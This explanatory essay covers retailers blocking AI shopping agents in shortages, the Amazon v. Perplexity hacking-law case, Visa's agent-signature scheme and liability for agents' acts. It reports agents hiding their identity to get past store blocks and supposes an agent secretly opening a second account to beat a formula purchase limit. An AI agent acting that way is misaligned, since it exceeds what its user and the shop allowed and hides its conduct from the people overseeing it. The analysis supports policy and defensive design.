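A stricter cut-off for blocking bots also tends to turn away more real customers. Suppose 3,000 people and 30,000 bot visits arrive at a sale. A filter that stops 99% of bots and wrongly refuses 1% of people lets in 300 bot visits and turns away 30 customers. A stricter setting might stop 99.9% of bots but refuse 5% of people, letting in 30 bot visits and turning away 150 customers. That could be a good trade for sneakers, but for a medicine it isn't obvious that turning away another 120 patients makes the sale fairer.

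### When a real customer sends a machine

If 300 of the 3,000 customers send AI shoppers, a detector that never makes a mistake will block all 300, a tenth of the shop's real customers. If the shop switches the detector off, the resellers' scripts get in too. No cut-off solves this, because a buyer's use of software is no longer strong evidence of what the buyer wants.

eBay ran into the problem in October 2026. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) describes how Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay profile within a short time. eBay concluded that someone had broken into the account. It removed the listings, reset his password and locked him out. The company was right that a machine was at work and wrong that a stranger controlled it. Wennerberg was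 selling, but an agent that orders quickly from a customer's account could raise the same alarm, and a parent locked out during a formula shortage would have more to lose than some listings.

An agent could identify itself in the user-agent string, a short line of text that a browser sends with each request to name its software. The string isn't proof of identity, since the sender can write anything in it. Shops can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the programs they want to keep out. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its list in late 2025, including the one that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. But eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it.

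Blocking by name stops only the agents that give their real names, which gives agents a reason to hide them. Before the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in shopping assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity then declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

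### Which shops let agents in

By late 2026 retailers had taken quite different positions on AI shoppers. Most of this table draws on Yildirim's October survey, and the information on eBay's ban comes from Gazetteer SF.

| Company | Policy on outside AI agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse and some other agents, and offers its own assistant |
| eBay | Bans third-party shopping bots |
| The RealReal | Is making it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out |
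| Kohl's, Tapestry (owner of Coach and Kate Spade) | Don't allow agents to complete purchases |
| Chewy, Neiman Marcus | Block some agents |
| Delta Air Lines | Doesn't yet allow agents to buy tickets |

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta had refused to remove the store from Muse. Users saw a popup calling Muse an unauthorized agent that violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, scrapes account data and bypasses the parts of the site that Amazon personalizes. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage, but this addresses only the complaint about login details.

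Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported that other shops accept agents. Shopify's payment system and Stripe's wallet, Link, work inside Muse. The orders Forter counted over Black Friday also show that many shops let agents through, although some may not have noticed them.

A retailer can also build its own channel for an AI company's customers. In November 2025, Target launched an app inside ChatGPT that let customers fill a basket and check out through their Target accounts. This arrangement suits a shortage fairly well because the retailer knows which account is buying, applies its own limits and can slow the whole channel down. When an outside agent uses the website as a person would, the retailer has to guess whether the shopper is an agent.

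Of the companies named here, only Amazon and Target sell much food or infant formula. Kohl's can block all agents without affecting people's access to food, so its policy is a poor guide to what a supermarket or pharmacy would do.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The legal fight over who may use AI agents to shop on a retailer's site began before Muse existed. When a user tells Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The assistant can browse and buy through the customer's own password-protected account.

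In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. About a year earlier, Amazon had asked Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site. Perplexity agreed but later started again with Comet, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Amazon alleged that the agents' requests looked like ordinary browsing, according to a summary for retailers by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

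The customers had agreed to all this but Amazon had not, so the case depended on whose permission counts. An earlier ruling supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their passwords with that company. A company that continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter breaks the hacking law (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

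In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized the access, even if its customers had. The injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold while Perplexity appealed.

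On August 4, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. As McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the panel reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and that this word means a person or a company. Because the assistant is "a tool, not a person", the law treats the user who operates it as the one accessing the computer. Perplexity therefore didn't access Amazon's computers, and the claim against it fails at the first step.

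The judges also reasoned that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary people might commit a crime by using an agent, and that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. They thought the injunction would do more harm than good. Judge Milan Smith wrote that it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. This time it relied on contract law, Constantin reported.

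### What a customer's permission is worth

The Ninth Circuit ruled that the customer is the visitor, which protects the agent's maker from one kind of claim, but it did not rule that a customer's permission overrides a shop's refusal. The customer has still agreed to the shop's terms, and the court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon may regulate access through them. Amazon can also keep blocking agents by technical means, because the ruling does not oblige it to serve them. A parent who sends an agent to Amazon against its terms is probably not committing a crime, but may lose the account.

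Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading the decision too broadly, since AI companies can still face contract, tort and intellectual property claims. The judges limited their ruling to Perplexity's assistant and the facts before them.

Where the browser runs may matter a lot for Muse. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so its requests to Amazon come from there, while Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud. A judge could therefore find that Meta accesses the shop, which would make the case look more like *Power Ventures*. No court has decided this, and Amazon has so far relied on its terms against Muse.

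The law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog carried McCarthy's article, compared the ruling with a 2007 case about Hannah Montana tickets. Ticketmaster sued RMG, which made software that brokers used to buy tickets, and won on several legal theories. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG kept helping the brokers after providing the software, for instance by passing their requests through its own network addresses. If the user of a tool is always the one acting, Ticketmaster should arguably have sued only the brokers. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users, and to hold the maker responsible beyond some point that nobody has yet defined.

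### How an agent can prove who sent it

A shop that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs identification that is harder to fake than a name, such as a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since.

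Visa introduced a scheme of this kind, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. It builds on an open internet standard for signing web requests, and a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the agent applies to Visa. If Visa approves it, the company's public key goes into a directory that shops can consult.
2. The agent attaches a signature to each request it sends. The signature covers the shop's web address, the page, the time of signing, an expiry time a few minutes later and a random number for use only once. It also covers a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
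3. The shop, or a security company that filters its traffic, looks up the public key and checks the signature. It rejects any request that has expired or repeats an old random number, so a thief who copies a signed request can't use it again.
4. The agent can also send signed details about the customer, such as a scrambled email address. A shop that already has this customer's address can then recognize them.
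5. At checkout, the agent sends the payment details with a signature that ties them to the same visit.

Visa vouches for the company behind the agent, and that company vouches for the customer. From the signature, the shop learns that the request is genuine and recent, that it comes from an approved company's shopping agent, and whether the agent intends to buy. The signature doesn't show whether the customer already has six tubs of formula at home or has sent another agent to the shop next door. A signed request can also be dishonest. Muse, for example, could have signed every one of its repeated holds on The RealReal.

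Signatures could also make the old detectors useful again. If the 300 customers' AI shoppers sign their requests, the shop can set those requests aside and apply its usual tests to the rest. Software that doesn't sign is then suspicious, because a legitimate agent has little reason not to.

That holds only if shops serve agents that sign. If a shop uses signatures to refuse agents more accurately, agent makers will have the same reason not to sign that Perplexity had not to identify its agent in the user-agent string. A shop with scarce stock would do better to offer signed agents a fair share, such as the same number of lottery entries as anyone else, and to turn away unsigned software.

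The scheme also gives whoever keeps the directory a good deal of power. If shops required signatures, a card network would in effect decide which agents may shop. A large company can get Visa's approval without much trouble, but a volunteer who writes a free shopping assistant for blind users may find that harder, and a script that someone runs at home has no company behind it.

### One limit per principal

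A purchase limit on scarce goods should apply to the principal, the person the agent acts for, however many agents that person uses. If a shop allows one tub of infant formula per customer, and a parent has three AI shoppers and four cards from two banks, the number of tubs the parent can buy depends on whether the shop counts people, agents, cards or banks.

| The shop counts | Tubs the parent can buy | Who would have to confirm the identity |
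|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts with AI companies | 3, or more with extra accounts | Each AI company |
| Payment cards | 4, or more with virtual cards | The card networks |
| Bank customers | 2 | The banks |
| People | 1 | A register that lists everyone once |

Signatures from agent companies let a shop establish only what the first row covers. Counting purchases per card is hardly better, because some wallets issue a new virtual card for each purchase, and the shop can't see that the numbers belong to one person. Banks check their customers' identity, so they are better able to confirm who is buying. But banks are uneasy about agents, and many are reportedly moving to block them from customers' accounts, according to Yildirim.

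Cryptography offers a way to reach the last row without telling shops who their customers are. Suppose a trusted register gives each person one secret number, s. For each sale, the person's agent calculates

N = H(s, sale)

Here "sale" is a label such as "infant formula, week 40", and H is a one-way function, so anyone can calculate N from s but nobody can work back from N to s. The agent sends N and a mathematical proof that N came from a number on the register, but never sends s.

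If the parent's second agent tries to buy another tub, it produces the same N, and the shop refuses the sale. The following week the label changes, so N changes too, and the shop can't link the two weeks' purchases. Ten shops that used the same labels could share their lists of N and enforce one limit across the town without exchanging names. A person who shops without an agent could use the same system through a phone or a card.

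The mathematics is easier than compiling the register the system needs, which must list everyone exactly once. Taiwan nearly had such a register for masks, and the United States lacks one. The European Union has told its member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which could in principle hold each resident's number. Visa's scheme doesn't solve the problem, because one person can have several email addresses. No system of this kind can prevent a reseller from paying people for their allowance.

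Signatures could help shops enforce one purchase limit per principal, but only with an identity system that most shops don't have. A shop could start with a cruder rule that requires signed agents and sets one limit per delivery address, which would stop a household from collecting extra formula through three apps.

### Who answers for an agent's act

Suppose a parent tells an agent to get formula, whatever it takes. The shop allows two tubs per customer, so the agent opens a second account and buys four, and the parent never learns how it got them.

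In September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the government's clearest statement so far on who is responsible for AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson objected to talking about agents as if they were people, since this could help companies avoid liability for harm they caused. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that it was too early for new laws and that "audit trails tell the real story".

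The Ninth Circuit also called an agent a tool, but it used the word to move responsibility from the maker to the user, while Ferguson used it to keep companies from passing responsibility to the software. Both positions can be right, because the FTC enforces consumer protection law against businesses and the court was interpreting a hacking law. But neither settles who "told the tool" to open the second account, because the parent asked for formula and the AI company decided how freely its agent could interpret the request.

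Ferguson's record suggests some sympathy for companies that make general-purpose tools. In 2024, the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented on the ground that other people had misused the tool. The FTC has since cancelled the order. By Ferguson's logic, Meta would not be to blame merely because a reseller uses Muse. It would be more open to blame if its own agent broke a shop's rules without the user asking it to.

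The audit trails Ferguson discusses would help separate the two cases. Zweifel-Keegan reads Ferguson's point as a demand for logs that show who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. For the four tubs, such a log would show whether the parent asked for a second account or the agent opened it unprompted.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, described a gap in hacking law to a Senate subcommittee. He agrees that an agent's acts are not independent of the people who made it, but the CFAA requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent gets past a shop's block on its own initiative, the parent didn't intend that and the company may not have either, so possibly nobody broke that law. The BOTS Act has a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of an agent told to get ten seats.

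The gap widens when the two arguments combine, because the maker of an agent like Comet doesn't access the shop under the Ninth Circuit's reading, and the user may lack the intent under Ohm's. The Software & Information Industry Association, which supported Amazon, complained that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). That uncertainty may also hurt agent makers, because a company that can't predict its liability has trouble insuring against it.

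Breaking a shop's terms can be a breach of contract even without bad intent, but the contract is with the parent, not the AI agent. Suing over two tubs of formula would be absurd, so the shop would more likely close the account. That would penalize a household that needs the shop and didn't choose how the agent bought the formula.

Holding the agent's company responsible for purchase limits would work better than holding each parent responsible, because one company can change the behavior of millions of agents. The company might overreact by refusing to buy scarce goods for anyone, which would leave its users worse off than people who shop by hand. A rule that protected companies from liability if their agents sign their requests and respect posted limits would reduce that risk. Someone who writes a script at home to evade the limit would still be personally responsible, and their intent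 would be easy to show.

### Does blocking protect the stock or the shop?

Shops also have commercial reasons to dislike agents. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wants to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon's real concern might be tens of billions of dollars in advertising, because ads are no use if software does the looking. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, emphasized that people use Perplexity's assistant for comparison shopping.

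Doctorow (2026) argues in *Agents vs ecommerce* that online shops were always going to block agents, because they profit from hidden fees and from prices that vary with what they know about the customer, and these practices can't survive software that compares the full price everywhere. Doctorow grants that agents also let shoppers cheat, for example with endless holds, but treats this as the smaller reason. The argument applies less well to a grocer with one posted price for everyone, which has less to hide.

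Amazon replies that it should be able to choose whom it deals with. In a statement reported by Constantin, a spokesperson said that companies placing orders for customers should be open about it and accept a refusal. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. It told the appeals court that the August ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents entering their secure systems (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). This concern has some basis, because an agent logged into a customer's account can do real damage if it goes wrong. The comparison with delivery apps is less convincing, because those apps sell their own service alongside the restaurant's food, while a parent's agent is closer to a neighbor shopping from the parent's list.

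Blocking agents also costs retailers sales. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of Muse's users make purchases averaging over $200, Yildirim reported. With 10 million users, that comes to at least $500 million if each of those buyers makes only one purchase. A shop that blocks agents gives up its share of these sales, which makes financial sense only if it expects to lose more by letting them in, through fraud, lost advertising revenue or customers who find a lower price elsewhere.

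The actions a retailer blocks can indicate its motive. A shop worried about scarce stock needs to control carts and checkouts, but has little reason to stop an agent from reading a price. The RealReal's measures fit that motive because they cover logging in, holding items and paying. Amazon also told ChatGPT's page-fetching program, which can't buy anything, to stay off its site. At the same time, Amazon was building up its own assistant, which has answered questions in the store's search bar since May (Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026)). Protecting scarce goods doesn't explain Amazon's block on that program, but the company may have other reasons for it, such as server load or the use of its data.

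The difference between reading and buying matters even more in a shortage. Suppose ten shops in a town each have 100 tubs of formula, and a rumor sends 300 parents to the nearest one. Two hundred of them leave with nothing while 900 tubs sit on other shelves. Agents that could check all ten shops would send those parents to one with stock, as the mask apps did in South Korea. Blocking all agents at every shop would prevent this help as well as the harm. Visa's label, which shows whether an agent is browsing or paying, would let a shop admit browsing agents freely and limit only those that are paying.

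A retailer's own agent raises the same problems as an outside one. If Amazon barred every agent except its own and let that one reorder infant formula automatically, households that used it would get formula first, while those that preferred another assistant, or none, would have to keep checking for stock. Retailers could more easily defend limits on scarce goods as customer protection if they applied them to their own software too.
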